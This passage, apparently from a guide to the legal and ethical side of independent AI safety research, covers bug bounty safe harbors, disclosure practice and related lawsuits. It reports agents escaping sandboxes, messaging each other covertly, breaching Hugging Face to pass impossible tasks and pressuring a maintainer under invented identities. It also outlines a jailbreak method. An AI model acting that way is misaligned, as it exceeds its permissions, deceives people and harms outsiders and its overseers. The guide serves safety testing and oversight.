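Such a clause takes away most of the promise's value, because a company that wants to sue can decide that the researcher acted in bad faith. The researcher won't know whether the company will do this until after the work is done. American courts often require a party to use its discretion under a contract honestly, but a researcher would have to go to court to rely on that, which a safe harbor is meant to prevent. Longpre and colleagues therefore called removing this discretion the most important condition of a legal safe harbor.

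Anthropic softens the clause by saying it will generally presume good faith if the researcher follows a list of rules. The code-hosting company GitHub also keeps the "sole right" to judge good faith, but tells researchers that asking first counts heavily in their favor. Companies have reason to want that right, because someone who demands money to keep a flaw quiet can also claim to be doing research.

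A safe harbor can exclude extortion without letting the company alone decide whether a researcher acted in good faith. HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programs for other companies, advises that the company and the researcher should try to agree on whether an action was in good faith and, if they can't, look to the usual practices of security research. It also advises companies not to withdraw protection retroactively because of a later disagreement. This is only guidance, and it doesn't say who should settle a dispute, but it gives a researcher a standard to cite other than the company's opinion.

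### HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research

In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that any of its customers can adopt. It is close to the legal part of the 2024 proposal. Under HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, an adopting company treats good-faith AI research as authorized, exempts it from terms of service and usage policies that would interfere with it, and promises not to sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technical protections. If someone else takes legal action, the company will make known that the research was in good faith, provided the researcher asks and the company has the information.

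The definition of good-faith AI research covers testing for a "flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which is broad enough to include biased answers and dangerous medical advice. Many security policies leave these out. The researcher must try to avoid harm and use the results mainly to make the system or its users safer. Conduct that may fall outside the definition includes withholding findings until the company pays, taking sensitive data, and copying the system to build a competitor.

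The protection applies to research "reported to us while this program is active", so a team that publishes without telling the company may lose it. The statement contains no right to publish and no promise about accounts. The exemption from the usage policy removes one reason for a suspension, but a company could still close the account if its terms let it drop any customer who poses a risk.

Safe harbors are also limited by scope. HackerOne tells its customers that adopting one does not change which systems their programs cover. A company could therefore display the safe harbor badge on its program page but leave its chatbot off the list of systems to test, so researchers should check the list before relying on the badge.

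No major AI developer appears to have adopted the text. HackerOne's announcement named no adopters and mentioned Anthropic only as a customer. The AI safe harbor field is empty in the May 2026 record of Anthropic's public bug bounty. It is also empty in the record of a program that Anthropic closed that month (Anthropic, 2026), although that record lists HackerOne's older Gold Standard Safe Harbor, which covers ordinary security research. An empty field is weaker evidence than a refusal, but Anthropic's own rules also conflict with HackerOne's advice on good faith. The closed program had both the Gold Standard badge and the "sole discretion" clause, so a researcher could not have known which would take precedence. OpenAI has run its main bounty on Bugcrowd, a rival platform. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026) reported that neither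 OpenAI nor Anthropic answered a request for comment.

Companies have to opt in to the AI version of HackerOne's Gold Standard, and adoption may be slow even among those that like the idea. The original dates from 2022 and is on by default for new programs, yet pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) found it on only 171 of 590 programs, or 29 percent.

The audit, by the makers of an automated tool for finding security flaws, also matters to anyone who plans to test with a script. Pwnkit classed 131 of the programs as banning automated tools and only two as clearly allowing them. It sorted the policies by keyword search and keeps its data private, so the counts are rough. HackerOne's conduct rules make each program's ban on automation binding. Repeated violations of the platform's rules on AI-generated reports can lead to a year's suspension.

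### What the developers' own programs cover

Anthropic's public bug bounty pays for reports of flaws in its code and infrastructure. Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations are out of scope, and its disclosure policy also excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models". Anthropic still invites people to email it about jailbreaks, with enough detail for its staff to repeat them. Anyone who does this sends the company proof that they broke its usage policy, and the safe harbor does not cover them. Anthropic is not known to have used a report this way, and if it punished people for reporting jailbreaks, others would soon stop reporting them. It could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to the policy that extends the safe harbor to these reports.

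Anthropic does authorize jailbreaking for people it accepts into a separate program, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. The program pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a method that works across many different questions. Participants get free access to a test version of the model and try to make it answer a set of questions about biological threats. They must sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not publish a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it.

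OpenAI's similar *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got the model to answer all five biology questions, and put prompts, answers and findings under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI (2026) later raised the reward to $50,000 and added GPT-5.6.

Secrecy is easy to defend while a method of getting bioweapon instructions still works, but harder once the company has fixed the flaw, because other developers could learn from the method and the public could learn how long the safeguard had been broken. A participant who wants to publish an academic paper should agree on publication terms with the company before signing.

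OpenAI (2026) opened a broader Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026. It covers attacks that use hidden text to take over a user's AI agent, if they work at least half the time. It also covers outputs that reveal proprietary information about a model's reasoning, although in 2024 OpenAI sent warnings to people who tried to see o1's reasoning. Ordinary jailbreaks remain out of scope, but OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. A chatbot that recommends a dangerous drug dose in one of every hundred answers clearly threatens users, but retraining it to be more careful about medicine may not count as a specific fix.

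OpenAI says it excludes most model behavior because it does not consist of separate bugs that engineers can fix one at a time. That is a fair reason not to pay for each bad answer, but it does not justify withholding legal protection. Under the July 2024 rules of its main bug bounty, OpenAI did not pay for jailbreaks but extended the safe harbor to "model issues research" that followed the policy. Those rules also took precedence over OpenAI's other agreements wherever they conflicted. If that wording is still in force, it gives researchers a good response to the ban on "unsolicited safety testing" in the current usage policies. However, the rules also required researchers to keep details confidential until OpenAI's security team released them.

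| Program | Harmful outputs | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public bug bounty (May 2026) | Out of scope | After Anthropic's written confirmation |
| Anthropic, model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | Only with consent, even after a fix |
| OpenAI, main bug bounty (July 2024 rules) | No reward, but the safe harbor applied | After OpenAI's authorization |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty (March 2026) | Mostly agent attacks; ordinary jailbreaks out of scope | Not covered in the announcement |
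| OpenAI, biology bounty (2026) | Universal jailbreaks on biology questions | Findings under a non-disclosure agreement |

Other developers set similar limits. Google's bounty program for AI products, which began in October 2025, excluded jailbreaks and asked users to report bad content through the product. Meta's 2024 safe harbor for Llama 2 covered ways to extract training data and similar privacy or security flaws. OpenAI also excludes jailbreaks from its policy on CVE numbers, the identifiers in a public catalog of software flaws, so a jailbreak does not get the public record that an ordinary vulnerability would.

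### Access agreements and their price

A few evaluators negotiate much deeper access. Under the October 2026 arrangement between Anthropic and METR, six METR staff can see roughly what an employee can. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with its four embedded assessors each define the scope of the work. The assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

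The comparison with bank examiners makes METR's position sound stronger than it is. METR is inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, whereas examiners work for a regulator and a bank can't refuse them.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a good deal of private information. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, the companies approved which non-public information could be released, and METR then wrote the public report. The public report includes facts that no outsider could have found, but readers can't tell whether a company withheld something because it would help attackers or because it was embarrassing.

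An agreement can limit that problem. It can restrict redactions to defined categories, such as security details and customer data, and set a deadline after which the evaluator may publish. It can also let the evaluator mark every redaction and report whether the redactions change the conclusions, as Transluce plans to do. Renewal terms matter too, because an evaluator who needs another invitation next year has a reason to soften a finding even if nobody asks them to.

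Most researchers never get this kind of access. Longpre and colleagues wrote that researchers had a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees helped people get into its access programs, while other applicants sometimes heard nothing. Klyman and colleagues wrote that much of the published research came from groups with direct connections to the companies they tested. OpenAI also has a network of outside red teamers, but it chooses the members and commissions their work. CyberScoop reported that some members take part for as little as five to ten hours a year.

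These arrangements are still worth having, since they give researchers access to raw reasoning and unreleased models. But they are a poor substitute for protecting uninvited researchers, because a company is unlikely to invite its harshest critics.

### Cathedral and Anthropic

A company and a tester can disagree about where permission ends, as Anthropic and the security startup Cathedral did in October 2026. Cathedral said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and had reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking its bug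 bounty rules. Cathedral answered that it had followed the standards of security research.

Anthropic's published rules support much of its complaint. Under those rules, researchers should exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it exists, and avoid opening data it exposes. A tester can usually prove access to a payroll system without reading the salaries. Anthropic's disclosure policy also excludes systems that a service provider owns or operates. If Cathedral's agents got in through a system run by a service provider, Anthropic had not authorized that step and had no power to do so.

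Cathedral's best argument is that its test was realistic, because criminals don't stop at the edge of a bounty program's scope. A test that avoided suppliers' software would have missed the route Cathedral's agents took, and customers whose details were exposed had an interest in someone finding that route.

That argument shows that Anthropic needed such a test, which a company can commission, but not that Cathedral had permission. Research standards don't clearly help Cathedral either, since one of the most common is to stop when a flaw exposes other people's data. How far Cathedral departed from that standard depends on what its agents opened and kept, and the two companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was. Automated agents make this kind of trouble more likely because they can move from a harmless first step to someone's private records before a person has looked at the logs.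 A team that uses them should set technical limits on what they can access.

### State laws and the EU code

Legislators could require the protections that companies have been slow to offer, but American states have not done so. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) reviewed ten measures on advanced AI in seven states. Four had become law, in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York. All of them regulate large developers, and none creates an offense or a safe harbor for researchers.

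The review is about people who use AI to look for flaws in other systems, so it bears only indirectly on people who test the AI itself, but the main risk it describes applies to both groups. The laws require developers to plan for catastrophic misuse, including cyberattacks, with thresholds such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. No ordinary study comes near these thresholds, but Disclose.io infers that developers comply by restricting anything that looks like a step toward such an attack. It also infers that developers now have a legal reason to refuse a suspicious request and little reason to ask whether the person has permission. It notes that companies were refusing such requests before the laws existed.

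Connecticut's law handles authorization better than the others. Its definition of a cyberattack covers only access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization", and only if the access damages data or a system or makes either unavailable. A security test with the owner's permission is therefore not a cyberattack, and a developer does not have to plan to prevent it. However, the definition does not stop the developer from blocking the tester, and it gives little protection to someone who jailbreaks a chatbot without permission, because what that person was authorized to do is in dispute.

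In 2024, Klyman and colleagues asked Congress to extend a proposed safe harbor for social media research, in the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, to generative AI. They also wanted the Defense Department's bug bounty for AI models to pay for reports of unsafe behavior as well as security flaws.

The European Union goes further in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, companies that sign agree to give "an adequate number of independent external evaluators" free access after release, including access to the version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise that they "will not take any legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing the models or publishing their findings.

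"Technical" retaliation would naturally include closing an account, so the clause combines both parts of the 2024 proposal. To qualify, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days.

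The protection is narrower than its wording suggests. The clause appears to cover evaluators given access under a company's own published criteria, so it may not help someone who simply opens an account. It concerns large-scale dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control over a model, so a chatbot that recommends wrong doses probably doesn't qualify. Companies can skip the access requirement for a model that is as safe as one already assessed, and Meta refused to sign the code. Researchers can't sue under the code, though a complaint to the EU's AI Office about a company that signed would carry some weight. The clause is still useful outside Europe, because researchers there can ask an American company that signed to extend the same promise to them.

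### Whether safe harbors shelter misuse

Companies worry that an attacker who gets caught will claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues answer that a safe harbor protects only people who can show afterward that they followed the rules, reported the flaw and harmed nobody. Someone who sold the jailbreak or used it for fraud would not be protected.

This argument is persuasive for a promise not to sue. The threat of a civil suit rarely deters criminals who use false names, so the promise gives them little, and the company can still block dangerous requests. The argument is less persuasive for exempting certain accounts from the company's filters, because a criminal can steal an exempt account or invent a university affiliation to get one. Registering studies in advance reduces this danger, because staff can phone the supervisor or notice when researchers registered to study medical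 advice start asking about nerve agents. Some danger remains, so a company would be right to keep some blocks in place for everyone.

Safety testing can add risk, because a careless research team can leak a jailbreak that nobody else had found. Klyman and colleagues go too far when they write that it adds none, on the grounds that foreign adversaries will find the same flaws regardless. A well-funded intelligence service might find them, but a lone criminal might not. Longpre and colleagues were more cautious and called for better evidence on the trade-off. The risk is a reason to include strict rules on handling dangerous material in a safe harbor, but not to threaten a team that counts how often a model gives wrong drug doses.

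### People whom a company's promise does not bind

A company can give up only its own claims. HackerOne's text warns researchers that it does not bind third parties, and GitHub tells them that other companies may still sue or call the police. In AI testing, several businesses often stand between the tester and the model. A researcher who reaches Claude through a cloud provider or a reseller such as OpenRouter needs to check that business's rules too, whatever Anthropic has promised. If an AI agent visits other people's websites during a test, the developer's promise does not bind the owners of those sites either.

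GitHub partly protects researchers whose reports affect another company. It passes on the substance of a report only after that company commits in writing not to take legal action over it, and it shares the researcher's identity only if the researcher agrees in writing. AI developers could do the same for flaws that affect several models.

A company's permission doesn't bind prosecutors either. The Justice Department has its own policy on good-faith research, and state and foreign authorities make their own decisions. Permission still helps in a criminal case, because it is hard to convict someone of unauthorized access when the owner authorized it. It helps much less when the material itself is illegal, as with some images.

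### Asking in writing

A researcher whose study doesn't fit any program can ask for individual permission, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's current policies both allow for. In the invented medical study, the team needs permission to send its 60 jailbreaks to Company A. The registration form that Longpre and colleagues sketched is a good model for the request. It lists the investigators and their institution, the account's API key, the purpose of the study, the dates, and the sensitive topics that would otherwise break the usage policy. The team should send an account identifier instead of the API key, because the key works like a password. It should also state how many prompts it will send and how fast, and when it plans to publish.

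The request should ask separately whether A permits the jailbreaks, whether it will keep the account open, and whether the team may publish, because permission to test doesn't cover the other two. The answer should come from someone with authority to give it, since A could later disown an approval from customer support. If A does not reply, the team does not have permission.

A might agree only if the team signs a non-disclosure agreement covering everything it finds. The team should refuse, or insist that the agreement cover only the jailbreaks. The team can already tell from its 540 ordinary questions whether the chatbot gives patients dangerous doses, and being able to publish that result matters more than being able to send 60 more prompts.

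## Running tests without harming outsiders or handling illegal material

A researcher accused of misusing a model needs records from the time of the test, because anyone can claim good motives afterward. Before sending the first prompt, the team should write a short plan that lists the products and accounts to test, the number and kind of prompts, and the events that would make the team stop. If the team wants to test something else, it amends the plan and dates the change. Registering the plan with a service such as the Open Science Framework gives it a date that the team cannot alter, and the team can keep the registration private until the study ends.

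Researchers should use their own accounts and invented data. If the terms allow two accounts, a tester can check whether an assistant leaks private messages by filling both with made-up messages and trying to read one account's messages from the other. The medical team can invent its patients instead of pasting in questions from a clinic.

Tests may still expose other people's data. If a chatbot's reply contains what looks like a real patient's name and diagnosis, the tester should stop and report it, as most safe harbors require, rather than send more prompts to see how many patients appear. Models make up plausible records, so the patient may not exist, but searching for the person to check would further invade their privacy if they do. The tester can record in the log that the reply contained a name and a diagnosis without copying either.

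A good log gives the reason for each prompt as well as the reply. An entry in the medical study might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and tester | March 3, 14:12 UTC, second author |
| System | Company A's API, project account, model version as shown that day |
| Prompt | Number 212 of 600, sent as written in the plan |
| Reason | To see whether the advice allows for a child's weight |
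| Reply | Saved in full; dose about four times the safe maximum |
| Unexpected events | None; no personal data |

Logs can also hurt the researcher. In a lawsuit, the company can usually demand to see them, and its lawyers could quote a note that a result "will finish Company A". Rewriting the entries later would be worse, because it would make the rest of the log look unreliable.

### What ethics boards review

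At American universities, institutional review boards review research on people. Under the federal rules, a study involves human subjects if researchers interact with living people to get information about them, or use identifiable private information. Sending 600 invented questions to a chatbot does neither, so a board would probably decide that the study didn't need review. It would review a version in which parents used the chatbot while researchers watched, or one that used real patients' messages.

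These boards don't normally check whether a study breaches a contract or a hacking law. Under the federal rules, they also aren't supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, which would seem to include a criminal's use of a published jailbreak. Asking the board is still worthwhile because it gives the team a record of having sought advice, but a decision that no review is needed doesn't mean the study is harmless.

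In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed code to the maintainers of Linux to see whether reviewers would catch it. The university's review board decided that the study was not research on people. The maintainers, whose time and trust the researchers had used without their consent, disagreed. In 2021 they stopped accepting contributions from the whole university, and the researchers withdrew their paper.

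### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

An AI agent, a model that takes a series of actions such as running code or visiting websites, can harm outsiders even when researchers are careful. In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI hacking test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities and put the models in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without direct internet access. But the sandboxes could reach an internal service for installing software, and that service could reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents exploited this service to get online and used it to leave messages for one another.

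The agents were looking for a way to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. One agent noted in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but continued to focus on the goal.

An internal OpenAI team saw some of the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not grasp their significance. The company rebuilt the software service and resumed testing. By July 11, agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it and said it had told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert three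 days later, and on July 21 the company announced that its models were responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

Turning off a sandbox's internet connection is therefore not enough if the sandbox can reach another machine that is online. Evaluators should check for such indirect routes before they start an agent, and someone with the authority to stop the test should watch outgoing traffic. Evaluators should also remove tasks that may be impossible, or give the agent an acceptable way to give up.

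### The lawsuits and the evaluator's liability

On September 29, 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. It alleges that OpenAI broke California's hacking law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, by knowingly causing access to Hugging Face's computers without permission. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST alleges OpenAI's staff had actual knowledge or showed "willful blindness". LASST's evidence includes the decisions to disable safeguards and set tasks the agents could not solve as intended.

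LASST sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which allows suits over business practices that break other laws. It is asking for an injunction against further unauthorized access but not for damages, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

OpenAI's agents did not hack LASST, and Hugging Face has not joined the case. LASST says it can sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the incident. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 in a doctors' association's lawsuit against the insurer Aetna. OpenAI may still dispute whether LASST's spending qualifies.

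California's attorney general, who can sue on the public's behalf without showing such a loss, filed a separate case on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, using a flawed environment "without proper oversight," and misled the public about its safeguards. It says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It also says OpenAI claims to have learned of the loss of control from Hugging Face, but according to OpenAI's published account, the company learned of it from an internal alert. In both accounts, Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did.

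*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to declare OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, order changes and take away profits from the risky practices. OpenAI answered that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab had found. No ruling had appeared in either case by early December 2026.

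The law that matters most to outside evaluators is a California statute that LASST cites, in force since January 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), it bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A university laboratory that runs a company's agent has "used" AI, so it could not make that argument if it were sued.

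The law removes only that defense. Someone suing the laboratory under the hacking statute would still have to prove that the laboratory knowingly caused the access, and the laboratory could argue that it had no reason to foresee the agent's behavior. That argument would be much weaker for a team that gave an agent open internet access after the summer of 2026, because by then several testers had publicly described what could happen.

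### The UK institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident that month. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so they did not have to escape. The agents needed to download tools, and AISI wanted to know what they could do under the same conditions as a human attacker. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking, which it can do as a trusted partner.

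AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project on GitHub and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

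The activity lasted from July 25 to July 28, when AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. AISI had no real-time monitoring of the evaluation itself. After the detection, staff stopped every run within about an hour and reviewed all 122. They worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify users the agents had contacted. This response is a good model for smaller teams that have an accident. AISI now requires a specific reason for giving agents internet access and is adding real-time monitoring.

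AISI also found faults in the test. Errors in some task instructions made the tasks appear unsolvable within the intended limits, and nobody had told the agents to leave real systems alone. Telling them would have been sensible, but evaluators should not rely on it. In some runs an agent went beyond the limits even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended, and AISI concluded that good containment should not depend on a model's compliance.

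The developers' cooperation gave AISI no authority over GitHub, which confirmed that some of the agents' actions violated its terms. A university team in the same position, but without government backing, could lose its GitHub accounts and face claims from the people its agent targeted.

Evaluators who work with a developer also need to agree with it on the test conditions. In a test by Irregular, a security firm, OpenAI's models got internet access by mistake and broke into a real website that shared its name with the test's fictional company. Irregular and OpenAI had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*. Testers can avoid such name clashes by using web addresses that end in ".test" or ".example", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register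 them.

Suppose Company B gives its medical app an agent that can reorder prescriptions. A test could send a real pharmacy an order for a dangerous dose. If the agent runs on the university's computers, the team can build a simulated pharmacy and block the agent from connecting to anything except that and Company B. If the agent runs on Company B's servers, the team cannot control where it connects, so it should ask Company B for a test version or leave the feature out of the study.

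### Output that is illegal to possess

Researchers can store most dangerous outputs securely, but in many countries making or keeping child sexual abuse imagery is a crime, even for safety testing done with a company's permission. If a tester asks an image generator for such a picture to see whether it refuses, and the generator produces one, the tester may have committed a serious offense.

The US federal ban on child sexual abuse material covers computer-generated images that look like photographs of real children, as well as altered images of identifiable children. It has no general exception for research. A person charged with possession has a narrow defense if they had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to law enforcement, without letting anyone else see them. This defense might help a tester who receives such an image by accident, but not a tester who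 set out to produce them.

In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge that a man had possessed obscene AI-generated images of children in his home, but allowed charges of producing and distributing them to proceed. The government appealed. The dismissal depended on the privacy of the home, so it is unlikely to protect someone who keeps such images on a university server.

A test could also bring in the police before the team can explain. US law requires online services that discover apparent child abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports to law enforcement.

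These laws protect children, but they also make it hard to test whether a model's safeguards work. *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025), from the British campaign group CARE, says the risk of criminal liability prevented developers from testing for this danger. It cites figures from the Internet Watch Foundation, which searches for child sexual abuse material, showing that the AI-generated kind had doubled in a year. British law already had a defense for people with a legitimate reason to possess an indecent image of a child, but it did not cover making one, which a tester's prompt might do.

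In November 2025 the UK government proposed a new defense for authorized testers. It covers child abuse imagery, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent, as the minister Lord Hanson explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025). The government attached it to a bill that became the Crime and Policing Act 2026 on April 29, 2026. CARE expected the testers to come from the technology industry and child protection charities, so a university post may not be enough to qualify. Anyone relying on the defense needs to confirm that it is in force and get authorization before testing.

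The same act creates an offense aimed at AI models optimized to produce child abuse imagery, according to the government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). A researcher who downloads such a model to study it could therefore face legal trouble before generating any images.

Congress does not appear to have passed a comparable defense for testers as of late 2026. A Senate bill first introduced in 2024, the PROACTIV AI Data Act, would limit the liability of developers who screen their training data for abuse images under federal guidelines. The bill would help keep the images out of new models, but it would not let an outsider test what a finished model can produce.

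Researchers without legal authorization should not run these tests. They can lawfully study related safeguards, such as by checking whether a product refuses to make sexual images of fictional adults. If an illegal image appears anyway, the tester should stop and call the university's lawyer immediately. Attaching the image to a bug report could count as distributing it, so the tester should describe the problem to the company in words.

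Text can be illegal to keep as well. In the United Kingdom it is an offense to collect information likely to be useful to a terrorist, which could include bomb instructions in a chatbot's saved replies. Since 2019 the statute has listed academic research as a reasonable excuse. A dated plan written before the test would help a researcher prove that excuse.

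## Whom to tell about a flaw, and how long to wait

A researcher who finds a dangerous flaw in an AI system should usually tell the developer privately, propose a publication date, and publish around that date even if the developer has not fixed the flaw. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, suits AI less well than ordinary software, because developers can rarely fix a jailbreak completely and the same jailbreak may work on competitors' models. Private reporting also broke down in two well-known disputes in 2026, one over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and one between Microsoft and a researcher called Nightmare Eclipse.

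### Making the report

A good report contains everything an engineer needs to reproduce the problem. For a software bug, the version number and a list of steps may be enough. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so an AI report also needs the number of attempts and failures. The medical team might write that 6 of its 540 ordinary questions produced a dose above the safe maximum. It would attach those six prompts with the full replies, the model version, the dates, and the medical reference it used to judge the doses.

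The report should also name a contact person, propose a publication date, and mention whether other companies are receiving similar reports. It should not mention money. When students in Malta asked FreeHour about a reward, their email was passed to the police as a possible threat. Wording can also make a report sound like a threat, so "We plan to publish on April 29 and would like to include your response" is safer than "fix this by April 29 or we publish."

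An automatic reply does not show that anyone has read the report, so the researcher should ask for a case number and the name of the person handling it. If nobody answers within five working days, the researcher should try another address. A hacker known as Rain Forest Puppy set that interval in a disclosure policy around 2000, which allowed publication if the vendor had not replied by then. Five days is too short a wait before publishing most AI findings, but it is a sensible time to send a second message.

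During the embargo, the company reproduces the flaw, works on a fix and tests it, while the researcher checks the fix and finishes the paper. The embargo's main purpose is to keep attackers from using the flaw before it is fixed. It does much less good when ordinary use causes the harm. For example, a parent who asks a chatbot about a child's medicine can get a dangerous answer without any attacker being involved, and secrecy leaves that parent without a warning.

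Publishing early is justified when attackers are already using the flaw, when someone else has published it, or when users are getting hurt and could protect themselves if they knew. Evidence of attacks belongs in the first line of the report to the company, because it may start a legal deadline. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of digital products to notify regulators of an actively exploited vulnerability within 24 hours, as Simon, Silverstein and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery*.

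Waiting longer makes sense if the company has a fix in testing and can name a release date, or if another affected company heard about the flaw late. A third unexplained request for more time is a poor reason to wait.

### The 90-day convention

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, made 90 days the usual embargo. When it started in 2014, it told vendors that it would publish a flaw after 90 days whether or not they had a patch. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports between researchers and vendors, already had a 45-day policy.

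In January 2015 Google's Project Zero published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled patch, and Microsoft complained publicly. Project Zero then added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors that were about to release a fix. In 2021 it began holding back technical details for 30 days after a timely patch, so that users had time to install it.

These rules assume that the vendor can fully patch the flaw, which may not be possible for a jailbreak. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains that a model learns from examples which requests to refuse. The boundary it learns is approximate, so it will always fail to refuse some harmful requests.

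Developers can make those requests much harder to find, but their advantage may not last. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that 1,700 hours of red teaming had produced no universal jailbreak against its newest defenses. A month later, the UK's AISI published a technique called Boundary Point Jailbreaking. The attacker starts with harmful prompts that the model always refuses and adds random distortions until some versions get through. The attacker then adjusts the attack text to increase the share that gets through, while gradually removing the distortions, until the plain prompts work too. Blocking one prompt found this way does not block the method. In April, AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours of testing.

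The researcher and the company should therefore agree at the start on what counts as fixed. For example, they might set a maximum failure rate for 100 reruns of each original prompt. Without such an agreement, an embargo that lasts "until the fix" may never end.

The time it takes to distribute a fix also differs. A company that runs its chatbot on its own servers can change it for every user in an afternoon, so 90 days may be longer than it needs. If a company has released a model's weights, it cannot change the copies people have already downloaded, so no embargo will be long enough to protect everyone who uses them.

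A fix can also disappear in a new version of a model, because the new training may not reproduce it. Companies can also undo a fix when they loosen filters that block too many harmless requests. Researchers should keep their test prompts and, where the terms allow, rerun them when a new version comes out.

### Private disclosure, immediate publication and silence

Most security researchers prefer to report privately. *Accusation, Trust, and the Future of Vulnerability Disclosure* (Simpson, 2026) cites a 2016 survey by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration in which 92 percent of researchers had used some form of coordinated disclosure. Seventy percent expected regular updates, and those who went public had often done so after communication broke down. Sixty percent said the threat of legal action might stop them from working with a vendor.

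Private disclosure is most justified when an attacker could use the finding and the developer can act on it. For example, if a prompt makes an assistant forward a user's email, publishing it immediately would expose people who had no chance to protect themselves.

The case for immediate publication is strongest when a finding warns users without helping attackers. If a chatbot tells parents to give four times the safe dose of a medicine, it can cause harm without any attacker, and a parent who reads the warning can call a pharmacist. Researchers should still tell the developer first, but a few days' notice may be enough if the errors are frequent and severe.

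Telling nobody is the hardest option to defend. Even when publication would help attackers and the developer cannot recall the model, as with a jailbreak that extracts weapons instructions from a downloaded model, a private report could help the developer make its next model safer. A researcher who fears prosecution has a better reason for silence, though a lawyer or a coordination center may be able to pass on the report without naming its source. Katie Moussouris, who founded Microsoft's first bug bounty program, considers publishing an unpatched flaw less than ideal but thinks "non-disclosure is far worse", according to The Record's *Microsoft calls zero-day releases 'never justifiable' as researcher threatens to drop more*. She blames vendors' threats for driving researchers to non-disclosure.

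### The developers' reporting channels

Developers generally handle reports of security bugs and bad model behavior through separate channels, and a report sent to the wrong one may get a form reply saying it is out of scope. The main channels in 2026 are listed below.

| Developer | Security bugs | Jailbreaks and harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public bounty on HackerOne | Email; a separate HackerOne program for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 |
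| OpenAI | Main bounty, on Bugcrowd | Safety Bug Bounty, mostly for attacks on agents; some other flaws case by case |
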